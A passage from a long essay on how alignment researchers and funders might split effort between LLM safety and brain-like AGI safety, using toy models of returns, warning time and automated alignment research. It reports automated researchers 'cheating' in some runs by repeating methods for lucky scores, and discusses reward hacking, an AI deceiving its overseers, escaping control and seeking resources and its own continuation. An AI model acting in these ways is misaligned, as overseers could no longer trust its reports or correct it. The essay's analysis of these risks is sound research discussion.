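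### What a short warning does to the value of early work

Suppose five people work on brain-like AGI for 15 years (75 person-years), and 1,000 LLM researchers join them on the day it first looks important. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year of early work is worth one divided by the total person-years of work done before superintelligence arrives. The table shows how that value depends on the warning time, meaning the time from the day the LLM researchers join until superintelligence arrives. The value with ten years' warning is set to 1.

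| Warning | Late person-years | Total person-years | Value of one more early person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10,000 | 10,075 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2,000 | 2,075 | 5 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,075 | 9 |
| 1 month | 83 | 158 | 64 |
| None | 0 | 75 | 134 |

Even within Byrnes's range of zero to two years, the value of early work changes by a factor of 28. The bottom of the table matters even to someone who mostly agrees with his critics. If they think there is a 90% chance of ten years' warning and a 10% chance of none, the no-warning case accounts for about 94% of the expected value of early work. So even if Greenblatt is right about the most likely course of events, there could still be a good case for starting early.

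The table's weak point is that it counts a late person-year as equal to an early one. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form or about what would help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The early research could address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. Somebody else might have done it anyway, and later researchers might have better tools.

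Dividing the value of work on brain-like AGI by ten for all four of Ord's reasons would remove almost any advantage it has in the earlier worked examples, but it would also count some of those reasons twice. In the formula, *p* already accounts for the chance of preparing for the wrong kind of AI, and spillover covers part of the work that others will do anyway.

Waiting until we understand the threat better makes sense only if our understanding will improve while there is still time to act. If brain-like AGI looks irrelevant until two years, or even two weeks, before superintelligence, a researcher who waits ten years will understand the threat little better than they do today. They will have better neuroscience and software, which will help somewhat, but not the partly built brain-like AGI that would make the wait worthwhile.

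Ord also names kinds of work that are better done early. One is finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction, since a correction matters more the sooner it comes. Others are training, which is useful for the rest of a career, and recruiting. He thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research with a long sequence of steps that people can't do in parallel also benefits from an early start. He was least sure about this point, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

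These considerations favour some early projects over others. If using the 75 person-years in the example to produce textbooks, clear problem statements and a record of failed ideas saved each of the 1,000 latecomers one month, it would save 83 person-years in total, when time was shortest. A funder could also save money now and spend it when the signs appear. Ord estimated that ordinary investment returns would let someone buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. But a funder can't hire many researchers with ten years of experience from a field of five people, especially with only a month's warning.

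### AI systems that do alignment research

The leading AI companies plan to hand much of alignment research to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* traces the plan to OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which in 2023 set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Jan Leike, who co-led that team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes instead for a model that does alignment research as well as humans and that humans can trust to do it, which he considers a much easier goal.

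In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a first success with AI agents. The agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the strong model's extra ability that the training recovered. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and reached 23%. Copies of Claude reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain did not carry over to a production model.

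*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to prompts that get around safeguards. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and used the scores to improve its next attempt. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

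Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best automated methods closed between 26 and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The comparison with human researchers was unequal, because they had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after submitting it. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Reviewers found what they considered cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, such as repeating a method until chance produced a good score.

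These are large gains on real problems, and in each case a benchmark defined success. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly for that reason, and contrast it with work that is hard to supervise, where people can miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of alignment research in general as enormously challenging.

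Designing a reward function for a machine that nobody has built is mostly the hard kind of work. An AI could help with parts of it, such as reading far more neuroscience than any person has time for or running thousands of small simulations of a proposed reward. But a reward that works in a small simulation could fail in a system capable enough to exploit its loopholes, and no existing benchmark would reveal that.

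### Three ways it could go

LLM-based systems might take over alignment research before brain-like AGI arrives. They could then do decades of human work in months, and most of what people do now would make little difference. A few specialists would still be useful, because somebody has to judge the AI's proposals, and a person who has spent years on the problem is more likely to spot a bad one.

Alternatively, LLM-based systems might speed up the search for the new paradigm more than the work of aligning it. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, describes this danger in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. In his scenario, huge numbers of fast AI workers advance capabilities while safety work is held up by its reliance on a small number of slow humans, and people must then either hold capabilities back very hard or hope that the problem is easy. Suppose that humans alone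 would find the paradigm in 15 years, and that AI makes the search five times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast. Brain-like AGI then arrives after three years, when researchers have done the equivalent of six years of alignment work instead of 15. In this case, work done today is worth more than it would be without AI.

Humans might also find the paradigm largely without AI's help, as Byrnes expects. He thinks LLMs, like search engines and programming libraries, are useful to the people who will make the discovery but can't make it themselves. In that case, people would also have to do nearly all the alignment work needed to prepare.

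There isn't much evidence about how far LLMs can speed up the search. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) doubts that today's networks can become transformative by themselves, but gives a 50% chance that they will find a better design by 2030. A reader replied that LLMs generate text about 100 times faster than people but acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next model, which takes weeks or months. The reader therefore saw no strong reason to expect LLMs to make the invention much easier.

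Another reason for doubt, from Ruthenis, is that an AI that automates today's research improves models the way people do now, only much faster. That leads to something fundamentally new only if today's research was already heading there. The argument applies to alignment too, since an automated researcher trained on the faults of LLMs may be excellent at fixing them but have little to offer on anything else.

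### Whether people can hand the problem over

People may never need to prepare for brain-like AGI if they can hand all research to AI systems first. In a forum debate about whether alignment research survives a change of paradigm, one commenter argued that this handover doesn't require anyone to understand later paradigms. It requires an AI that can replace people at every kind of intellectual work and whose judgement they have good reason to trust. They can test its judgement on questions other than how to align future systems. The AI could then solve that problem itself or avoid it, for instance by sticking to kinds of AI that people already know how to align. The commenter thought careful use of today's methods might reduce the risk from handing over to a superintelligence to about 25%, perhaps considerably lower.

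The post's author replied that handing the work to AI would go wrong because of "slop", meaning research that looks fine on a quick reading but isn't. To hand over safely, people must be able to tell sound alignment research from slop and be confident that the AI's more powerful successors will stay aligned. In the author's view, those two problems are the core of aligning superintelligence, so people would have to solve them before they could safely hand over the work.

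The disagreement is about whether trust in a mind can replace checking its work. People often rely on a surgeon or an engineer whose reasoning they can't follow, because surgeons and engineers have a long record of results. No human or AI has a record of aligning AI built on a new paradigm. An AI's good judgement in other areas is some evidence that it would do this well too, but weaker evidence than a patient has about a surgeon.

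Byrnes makes two objections to AI help, both about AIs from the new paradigm. The first is that an AI that doesn't care whether the problem gets solved will at best try to impress people, who have often been impressed by alignment ideas that were wrong, and at worst deceive them. He also thinks that by the time such an AI is good enough to help with alignment, it could much more easily invent superintelligence. Inventing superintelligence would take a little more trial and error, while alignment would take new concepts for problems nobody has met yet. Progress toward superintelligence is also easier to check, because a developer can run a new learning algorithm and see whether it does better, but can't run a future superintelligence to see whether its motives hold.

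He welcomes help from LLMs but expects them never to become good enough to do the research on their own. This part of his case is only as strong as that forecast. The 2026 experiments don't refute the forecast, since a benchmark guided them throughout, but they make it harder to dismiss the possibility that LLMs will do much of the work.

### Discounting for work that AI would do anyway

In the formula for marginal value, *p* should count only the cases in which human work now still makes a difference. Suppose someone gives brain-like AGI a 20% chance of coming first. These invented numbers divide up that 20%:

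| Before brain-like AGI arrives | Chance | Value of human work that remains | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based systems take over alignment research | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| They speed up discovery more than alignment | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Humans find the paradigm largely unaided | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The discount halves the value of work on brain-like AGI, so the 20% probability of brain-like AGI enters the formula as 10%. With 5 people on brain-like AGI, 1,000 on LLMs and 5% spillover, one more researcher on brain-like AGI is worth 3.7 times as much as one more on LLMs before the discount and 2.0 times as much after it. The break-even probability rises from about 5.5% to about 10%, so someone who puts the probability of brain-like AGI at 9% would now favor work on LLMs.

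The same discount may apply to LLM research. If AI will soon fix the known faults of LLMs more cheaply than people can, a human who works on those faults today adds little too. If both kinds of work lose half their value, the discount cancels and the break-even probability returns to 5.5%. But some LLM research helps make the first automated researchers trustworthy, and people have to do that work before they hand research over to AI. If LLM research as a whole loses only a fifth of its value while work on brain-like AGI still loses half, the break-even probability is about 8.5%.

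A discount of one half is probably too large for anyone who has estimated *p* strictly. If LLM-based systems can take over all of alignment research, they are very likely the first AGI that matters, so that possibility belongs in the other 80%. Brain-like AGI mostly comes first in futures where LLMs have fallen short, and in those futures LLMs would also be worse at alignment research. If that lowers the chance in the first row from 50% to 20%, and the other two rows share the rest equally, 74% of the value remains. A *p* of 20% then enters the formula as about 15%.

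## How a field should divide its effort

Someone choosing where to work can take the rest of the field as fixed, but a funder who pays for hundreds of researchers can't and has to decide how many should work on each paradigm. Even a funder who cares only about expected value should usually pay for work on more than one paradigm.

### Why spread effort at all

Alignment researchers have reason to spread their effort because returns diminish, whereas investors hold many shares because they dislike risk. If the thousandth person working on LLMs achieved as much as the first, a field maximizing expected value would put everyone on the most likely paradigm. But the thousandth person probably adds much less, so the field loses little by moving a few people to other paradigms.

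Suppose 999 people work on LLMs and one works on brain-like AGI, which has a 5% chance of coming first. Suppose also that the stakes are equal, returns are logarithmic and work on one doesn't help with the other. Moving 49 people from LLMs to brain-like AGI lowers the expected progress on LLMs by 0.95 × ln(999/950), or 0.048. It raises the expected progress on brain-like AGI by 0.05 × ln 50, or 0.196, which is about four times the loss.

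The field should keep moving people until the next one would do no more good on brain-like AGI than on LLMs. At that point the marginal value of a researcher,

*p* · *s* · *g*′(*n*)

is equal for every paradigm that has anyone working on it. A paradigm should get nobody if even its first researcher would be worth less than that. In terms of calculus, this is the condition for maximising the sum of *p* · *s* · *g*(*n*) over all paradigms when the total number of researchers is fixed and returns diminish.

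With logarithmic returns, *g*′(*n*) is 1/*n*, so each paradigm's share of the researchers should equal its share of the total *p* · *s*. If brain-like AGI had a 5% chance of coming first, and alignment work would make the same difference whichever paradigm came first, a field of 1,000 people would put 50 on it. If the work would make three times as much difference in the brain-like case, the share rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or about 136 people.

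The curve ln(1 + *n*/50), on which early researchers are less productive, gives a very different answer. The condition becomes 0.05/(50 + *n*) = 0.95/(1,050 − *n*), so *n* is 5, about as many as work on brain-like AGI now. With triple stakes, *n* is 100. The table shows the best *n* for other curves and probabilities, with equal stakes.

| Curve *g*(*n*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
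|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln *n* | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| ln(1 + *n*/10) | 0 | 41 | 194 | 500 |
| ln(1 + *n*/50) | 0 | 5 | 170 | 500 |
| √*n* | 0 | 3 | 59 | 500 |
| ln(1 + *n*/200) | 0 | 0 | 80 | 500 |

Byrnes has remarked that the exact probabilities of his three categories of AGI (brain-like, prosaic and other) hardly matter as long as people are preparing for all of them. This is roughly right about whether anyone should work on brain-like AGI, since someone who gives it a 20% or 50% chance should want people on it whichever curve is correct. But it is wrong about how many people should, because on ln(1 + *n*/50), going from 5% to 20% raises the best number from 5 to 170. If the chance is only a few percent, even whether anyone should work on it depends on the curve, because on that one the best number is zero until the chance passes about 4.5%.

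The estimate of *p* also doesn't need to be very precise. On the logarithmic curve with *p* at 5%, the ideal number of people is 50. A field that sends 25 gets 93% of the gain from going from one person to 50, and one that sends 100 gets 89%, but one that sends 5 gets only about half. So a field loses very little if its estimate is off by a factor of two, but much more if it is off by a factor of ten.

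The best split also depends on the size of the field. If returns follow ln(1 + *n*/50), a field with fewer than 900 people should put nobody on a paradigm with a 5% chance, and a larger field should assign it one in every twenty people beyond the first 900. At those odds, the number working on brain-like AGI should rise from 5 to 55 if the field doubles from 1,000 people to 2,000. Funders who rightly ignored brain-like AGI when the field was small may therefore need to reconsider as it grows.

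Spillover reduces all these numbers. If a share *c* of LLM research also helps with brain-like AGI, and returns are logarithmic, the best share of dedicated researchers is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

and it is zero if *p* is no larger than *c*. With 5% spillover and a 5% chance, a field of 1,000 therefore needs no dedicated researchers at all, because the people working on LLMs already supply as much help as a 5% chance justifies. At a 10% chance it needs 53, and at 20% it needs 158.

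But an average can hide a gap. In the earlier example, all the spillover goes to reading and testing the system, and none goes to the other half of the problem, the system's reward function. In that case, even at a 5% chance, 25 people should work on the reward function, five times the upper estimate of how many people work on brain-like AGI alignment today.

### Rival methods for a single goal

A field can also spread its effort over several methods for solving one problem. People often call this hedging too, but these methods can substitute for each other, while solutions for different kinds of AGI can't. If the first AGI is an LLM, a perfect solution for brain-like AGI doesn't help, and a second good solution for LLMs adds little to the first. Similarly, if one method for designing a reward function has a 60% chance of working and a second method's success is independent of it, the second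 can make a difference only in the 40% of cases where the first fails.

The standard model of how a field should divide its effort between rival methods comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his example, many chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can build models out of toy parts and guess. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it, and they have not yet found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but a "philosopher-monarch" who could assign scientists to projects would have had some of them build models.

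In the model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kn*</sup>). Here *p* is its chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which keeps the algebra simple. The monarch then does best by giving the better method

*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>) / (2*k*)

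of the *N* workers. If this comes to *N* or more, everyone should use the better method.

Suppose 100 chemists can use either X-rays, which have at most a 60% chance of success, or models, which have at most a 20% chance. If *k* is 0.2, a method reaches 63% of its potential with five people, and the monarch should put 53 people on X-rays and 47 on models. The chance of success is then about 80%, compared with 60% if everyone uses X-rays. If *k* is only 0.01, even 100 people would fall well short of the X-ray method's potential, so the monarch should put them all on it.

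Kitcher's algebra assumes that two methods can't both succeed, which is questionable for molecules but true by definition for paradigms, since only one of them can come first. The algebra therefore suits the choice between LLMs and brain-like AGI rather well. Unlike the earlier curves, it also allows for the possibility that research on LLMs is close to the limit of what any number of people could achieve. In that case, even a small chance of another paradigm justifies moving many researchers to it. With 1,000 researchers, a 5% chance of brain-like AGI and a *k* of 0.01 for both, 353 people should work on brain-like AGI. But today's methods for aligning LLMs are imperfect enough that this limit looks distant.

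Kitcher also considers a method that achieves little until it has a critical mass of workers, then improves quickly and levels off. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its potential, the field should divide its workers between them. If a method needs the whole workforce or more, everyone should join the better method. In such cases, the division where an extra worker would add equally to either method can be the worst one instead of the best.

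### Whether self-interest produces a good division

No monarch assigns scientists to methods, but Kitcher shows that ambition can partly do the same job. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method then becomes less attractive as more chemists use it, because each has a smaller chance of winning. In the example with *k* at 0.2, the chemists settle at 75 on X-rays and 25 on models. This division isn't ideal, but it still gives about an 80% chance of success.

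Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this rule is especially good at dividing people among research programmes when a second success is worth little to society. But Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, and that Kitcher and Strevens take for granted that published findings can be replicated.

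These models also assume that scientists know how many people work on each project and how much one more would help. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and one that needed more people. When every scientist could see what all the others were doing, they divided themselves well between the two. The less each scientist could see, the more of them chose the easy project, and when they could see only a small neighbourhood, nobody worked on the hard one. Scientists counted only the colleagues they could see, so they overestimated how much they would add to the popular project.

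Disagreement about how easy the projects were did less damage, typically sending between 1 and 12% of the 500 scientists to the wrong project. But in a community of only 50, about 17% chose the wrong project, and they erred in the other direction, towards the hard one. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that real communities are unlikely to divide themselves well under the priority rule, and that the rule may make crowding worse.

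Alignment researchers are better informed than the simulated scientists, since they can look up rough headcounts. They can still get a distorted picture from the people around them. Someone at an AI company, for example, may talk mostly to colleagues who work on that company's models. Muldoon and Weisberg make the same point about laboratories, where colleagues tend to work on similar problems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes another failure, which Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman found in a simulation. The simulated scientists usually work on the hypothesis that looks best but sometimes explore the alternative. If each explores only as much as suits them, they leave exploration to others and the community does too little of it. An alignment researcher who is glad that somebody else is working on brain-like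 AGI may also be leaving exploration to others.

Simulations don't always show that a variety of approaches is best. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists searching an unknown landscape for significant discoveries. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's reasoning and showed that deliberately looking for novel approaches is not necessarily the best strategy.

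Prizes are also less useful for dividing researchers among possible futures than among methods. A chemist who finds the structure of a molecule can expect to collect the prize, but someone who works out how to align a brain-like AGI might wait 20 years for anyone to need the result, and others may have improved on it by then. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) shows that this prospect can drastically reduce work on future technologies.

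In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides their time between a technology in use today and one that will replace it with probability *p*. Improving today's technology earns a return immediately, but improving the other earns one only if it takes over and nobody else has improved it further in the meantime. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *v*), where *v* is the chance that someone else improves it further. The scientist ignores the value of their work to whoever makes that further improvement, while a planner would count it.

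Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new technology takes over and an 80% chance of a further improvement, and each improvement raises quality by 20%. If the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent, the scientist spends less than 1% of their time on the new technology, while a planner would have them spend 12%. If a further improvement is certain, the scientist spends no time on it.

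Acemoglu's model is about profit, and many alignment researchers are trying to do good. But they also need jobs and a reputation, and work on current models is more likely to provide both soon. Acemoglu thinks researchers with unusual beliefs, skills or tastes partly correct the problem, because some of them will work on the future technology anyway. Byrnes is one such researcher, but one person can correct the problem only partly at most, and nothing ensures that a field will have the right number of them.

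### What people believe and what they work on

Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A scientist may think a theory is probably false but develop it anyway for the good of the community. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that continents could not move. A few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

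In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes described the opposite pattern among people who worry about AI catastrophe. He wrote that they often gave a probability of 50% or more to transformative AI coming from something unlike an LLM, but spoke and acted as if the probability were near zero. This was his impression from reading and occasional conversations, and he said it didn't fit everyone.

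He offered two explanations. The uncharitable one is that some people don't really believe the probabilities they state. The charitable one is that they think the LLM scenario is more urgent and more tractable, so they reasonably focus on it while admitting it may not happen.

Suppose researchers in a field think AGI has a 50% chance of coming from LLMs, a 25% chance of being brain-like and a 25% chance of being something else. Of the 1,000 people who work on LLMs or brain-like AGI, 5 work on brain-like AGI. On the logarithmic curve, that division is right only if differences in urgency and tractability make work on brain-like AGI worth about a hundredth as much as work on LLMs, when both have the same number of people and each is valued in its own scenario. On ln(1 + *n*/50), the division is right if those differences make it worth about a tenth as much.

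A tenfold difference is believable because researchers can already test ideas on LLMs, and because a danger that may arrive in three years leaves less time than one that may arrive in fifteen. A hundredfold difference would need a much stronger argument. The charitable explanation is therefore plausible to someone who thinks the first few dozen researchers would progress slowly, but not to someone who thinks a tiny field has very high returns. Spillover could also account for much of the gap.

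### Funders' portfolios

Training programmes and funders already use portfolio reasoning. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, says it supports a diverse set of agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios. It has supported work on interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that do not act as agents. It has also supported research meant to apply to many kinds of system, including John Wentworth's work on the kinds of agents that selection pressures tend to produce.

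The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, invites research from a similarly wide range of disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, also divides its money among whole causes. It keeps separate portfolios for areas such as global health and catastrophic risks so that its funding doesn't all depend on one view about what matters most.

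A set of projects can use many methods and still depend on one assumption about how AGI will be built. If ten projects use ten disciplines to make LLMs safe, the others can still succeed when one method fails, but all ten lose much of their value if LLMs don't lead to AGI. A funder who wants to hedge against that should ask which projects would still be useful if another paradigm came first, and how many would help with brain-like AGI in particular.

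Such a funder may have trouble finding good proposals. A proposal to test a training method on an existing model can specify the experiment, the benchmark and the date of the result, but one to work out what reward function would make a future machine care about people can specify much less. Funders who need to defend each grant in advance will therefore tend to reject proposals of the second kind one at a time, without deciding that brain-like AGI deserves no work. One remedy is regranting, in which a funder gives individuals with different views their own budgets to award.

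### Nobody allocates the field

Nobody has the power to impose the best division of effort. AI companies hire people to work on their own models, academics choose their own topics, and independent researchers do as they like. But an individual can use the rule by comparing the marginal value of their work in each paradigm at the field's current size, and joining the paradigm where it is higher. If people do this one at a time, and returns diminish, they end up close to the division that a central planner would choose.

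Too many researchers may switch to brain-like AGI if they all move at once. If the best number working on it is 50, and 200 people move there in one year after reading a persuasive essay, the later arrivals would have done more good on LLMs. So few people work on brain-like AGI now that this problem is distant, though a smaller version could arise sooner if several newcomers independently take up the same question.

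Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that the division of research depends on institutions as well as on the "invisible hand" of researchers' independent choices. Established scientists find it hard to change methods, so what students learn and whom laboratories recruit shapes a field for years. A training programme like MATS can influence the division more easily than a funder who tries to persuade an established LLM researcher to learn neuroscience.

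In Kitcher's model, institutions can also help when a method needs a critical mass of scientists. No scientist gains by switching to it alone, so the whole community can remain stuck on the other method. A laboratory director can solve this by moving a group together, and a funder could do the same for brain-like AGI by hiring a team of ten instead of waiting for ten people to decide separately.

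### Research built on doubtful assumptions

A different objection is that the field should not diversify into research programmes whose foundations are uncertain. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) claims that AGI will probably turn out either extremely well or catastrophically. Rejecting an alignment method that would have worked delays a safe AGI, but this is far less bad than trusting a method that doesn't work, which may help build an unsafe one. Worley concludes that researchers should be willing to miss some programmes that would have succeeded if this helps them avoid ones that fail unexpectedly. He also recommends making as few assumptions as possible and choosing those that would do the least harm if wrong.

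One of Worley's examples concerns moral facts. Suppose designers build an AGI to treat the Golden Rule as a fact, and Alice wants to eat cake but doesn't want anyone else to have any. The AGI might conclude that she must not want cake herself, and deny it to her. If there are no moral facts, the assumption has made the outcome worse for no reason. Worley thinks it safer to build an AGI that remains undecided about whether moral facts exist.

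Byrnes's programme rests on debatable assumptions, such as that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch and that all human desires trace back to an innate reward. By Worley's standard, that is a reason not to use a reward function whose safety depends on them. It is a much weaker reason not to do the research, because a programme that fails unexpectedly does its damage when somebody relies on the result, and researchers who study it for ten years may find the flaw before then.

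In this comparison, Worley also assumes that ignoring a good method only causes delay. That is true if developers wait for a safe design. But if they build brain-like AGI as soon as they can, whether or not anyone knows how to align it, ignoring the one programme that would have worked could be as disastrous as trusting one that doesn't. A field that works almost entirely on LLMs is also relying on the uncertain assumption that the first AGI that matters will be an LLM.

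Worley's advice is more useful for choosing projects within brain-like AGI. A study of how any reward-driven planner might come to deceive its designers needs fewer assumptions than a proposal to copy a reward function from a particular circuit in the hypothalamus. The study would still be useful if Byrnes were wrong about the circuit, and probably also if the first AGI were a reward-driven system that didn't much resemble a brain.

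### Work that suits any paradigm

If researchers can do work that helps whatever kind of AI comes first, they might not need to hedge. The abstract theory of agent foundations is meant to help in this way, as is some interpretability and containment research.

When a field is divided in the best way between two paradigms, a specialist is worth the same in either. A generalist who is half as useful as a specialist in each paradigm is then worth as much as one specialist, so general work is the better hedge if it is more than half as useful as specialist work in both. The threshold is higher if the field has neglected brain-like AGI. In the earlier example, with 5 people on brain-like AGI, 1,000 on language models and no spillover, a generalist would have to be more than 90% as useful as a specialist to beat someone working directly on brain-like AGI.

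Few kinds of work are likely to keep that much. A theory that covers every goal-directed system may be too abstract to help a developer choose a reward function, and a tool that works on every neural network may fail on a design that doesn't use one. General work has a clear advantage for Byrnes's third category, AGI that is neither prosaic nor brain-like. Researchers can't specialise in a design that nobody has thought of, so general work is the only technical preparation a field can make for it.

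## Whether anyone can make progress on a system that does not exist

People who call research on brain-like AGI too speculative can mean several things. They may mean that researchers have nothing to run experiments on, so they can't find out when they are wrong. They may mean that nobody knows the system's details, so a solution designed today won't fit it. Some suspect that the danger is made up. Others accept that the danger is possible but would wait for evidence before working on it. Answering one of these complaints often doesn't address the others.

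### Whether the danger is made up

In 2026, Byrnes wrote a post on why he expects future AI to be ruthless. A reader asked how he would answer the charge that he had nothing to say about existing AI and was worrying about something people had "made up because it's the most worrying hypothetical to talk about". Byrnes referred the reader to *3. Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, where he replies to people who dismiss a risk as hypothetical or as science fiction. He points out that some hypotheses are true, and that brain-like AGI, unlike time travel, is physically possible.

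Byrnes also thinks people are too afraid of looking foolish. Early in the COVID pandemic, some politicians stockpiled ventilators that nobody used, and critics mocked them for wasting money. Byrnes thinks the politicians were right to buy the ventilators, given what they knew at the time, because the cost was tiny compared with the possible benefit.

The reader still objected that Byrnes seemed to base every step of his reasoning on how he had defined things he was sure somebody would invent. The objection is partly fair, because Byrnes does define brain-like AGI as able to do whatever people can do. But the human brain shows that some algorithm with those abilities is possible, and Astera is paying people to look for it.

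The claim that such a machine might not care about people doesn't follow from the definition either. Byrnes's evidence for it includes high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about what is honourable or just but aren't motivated by the answers. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, all have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely. These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't come with any particular set of social drives, but much weaker evidence that an uncaring machine would try to escape human control, which Byrnes has to argue for separately.

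The reader is also right to warn about selection, because anyone who searches for the most frightening possibility will find one. How frightening brain-like AGI sounds is therefore not evidence of how likely it is. Researchers can allow for this by using a low estimate of *p*, but brain-like AGI would still be a real possibility.

### Learning without the machine

The best-known case for sticking to problems that researchers can test is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It argues that discussing superintelligent agents could lead to needless speculation, and it focuses on five problems that people could already study by experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, also prioritizes research areas that already have empirical support.

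One reply is that brains exist, and people can experiment on them. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others that are central to parenting and to the longing for company after isolation. If Byrnes claims that a certain signal triggers a certain drive, neuroscientists can test that claim.

Other researchers have reached similar ideas from a different direction. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions (scores that a learning system tries to reduce), each of which might train a different part of the cortex. The essay credits Byrnes with new insight into how the brain trains itself.

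This reply answers the complaint about feedback only for research on brains. An experiment on mice can show how a drive works in mice, but not whether a programmer's version of the drive would still work in a machine that thinks faster than people and has had no childhood.

Programs that learn from reward exist too, and they already fail in some of the ways Byrnes expects. They have a long record of finding strategies that score well but that nobody intended. People want these programs to find clever solutions that their programmers would never have thought of. Byrnes argues that a program with this ability will also find loopholes the programmers didn't foresee, and that the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

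Byrnes gives the example of a researcher building an AI to increase a bank balance. The researcher would almost certainly write a reward function based on the balance, and Byrnes thinks it would work until the AI was competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Amodei and colleagues likewise suggested that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. Tests on small agents can therefore expose a bad reward function, but they can't show that a reward function is safe.

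It is less clear what LLMs can add to this evidence. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes complains that chatbots have persuaded many people that AI now follows instructions in a common-sense way. A coding assistant asked to make sure that a file has no memory leaks usually won't delete all the code, although that would technically remove any leaks. A reader of *3. Two subsystems* asked whether this behaviour showed that developers already know how to make AGI helpful. Byrnes called it irrelevant, because LLMs and brain-like AGI are too different. If he is right, the misbehaviour of LLMs isn't strong evidence for his view either, and he has to rely mainly on programs that learn from reward without first imitating people.

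Theory can sometimes settle a question before anyone can run the experiment. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues cite this as a case where people had to rule out a disaster by theoretical analysis because they couldn't wait and see. But the physicists had well-tested laws to calculate with, and nobody has comparable laws for how a learning system's motives depend on its reward, so a theoretical argument about brain-like AGI deserves less confidence.

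### How much the missing details matter

Shah and colleagues also argue that safety measures are much easier to design when people know how a dangerous ability will arise, and that research aimed at future problems may produce measures that turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary.

Byrnes replies that safety depends more on what a system learns to pursue than on the kind of network that does the learning. A reader once asked him whether networks such as a neural Turing machine, which can read from and write to a separate memory, would count as brain-like. He answered that the choice of network mattered little for safety, but that it mattered a great deal whether the network learned from examples of correct answers or from reward, and how its programmers calculated the reward.

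Some conclusions about safety seem to require very few details about how the system works. Whatever its learning rule, an AI that cares about what the world will be like months from now will usually achieve more of what it wants if it keeps running and gains resources. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Even curiosity can lead to it, because an AI that wants new things to study might decide that people won't supply enough of them and look for ways to control its situation.

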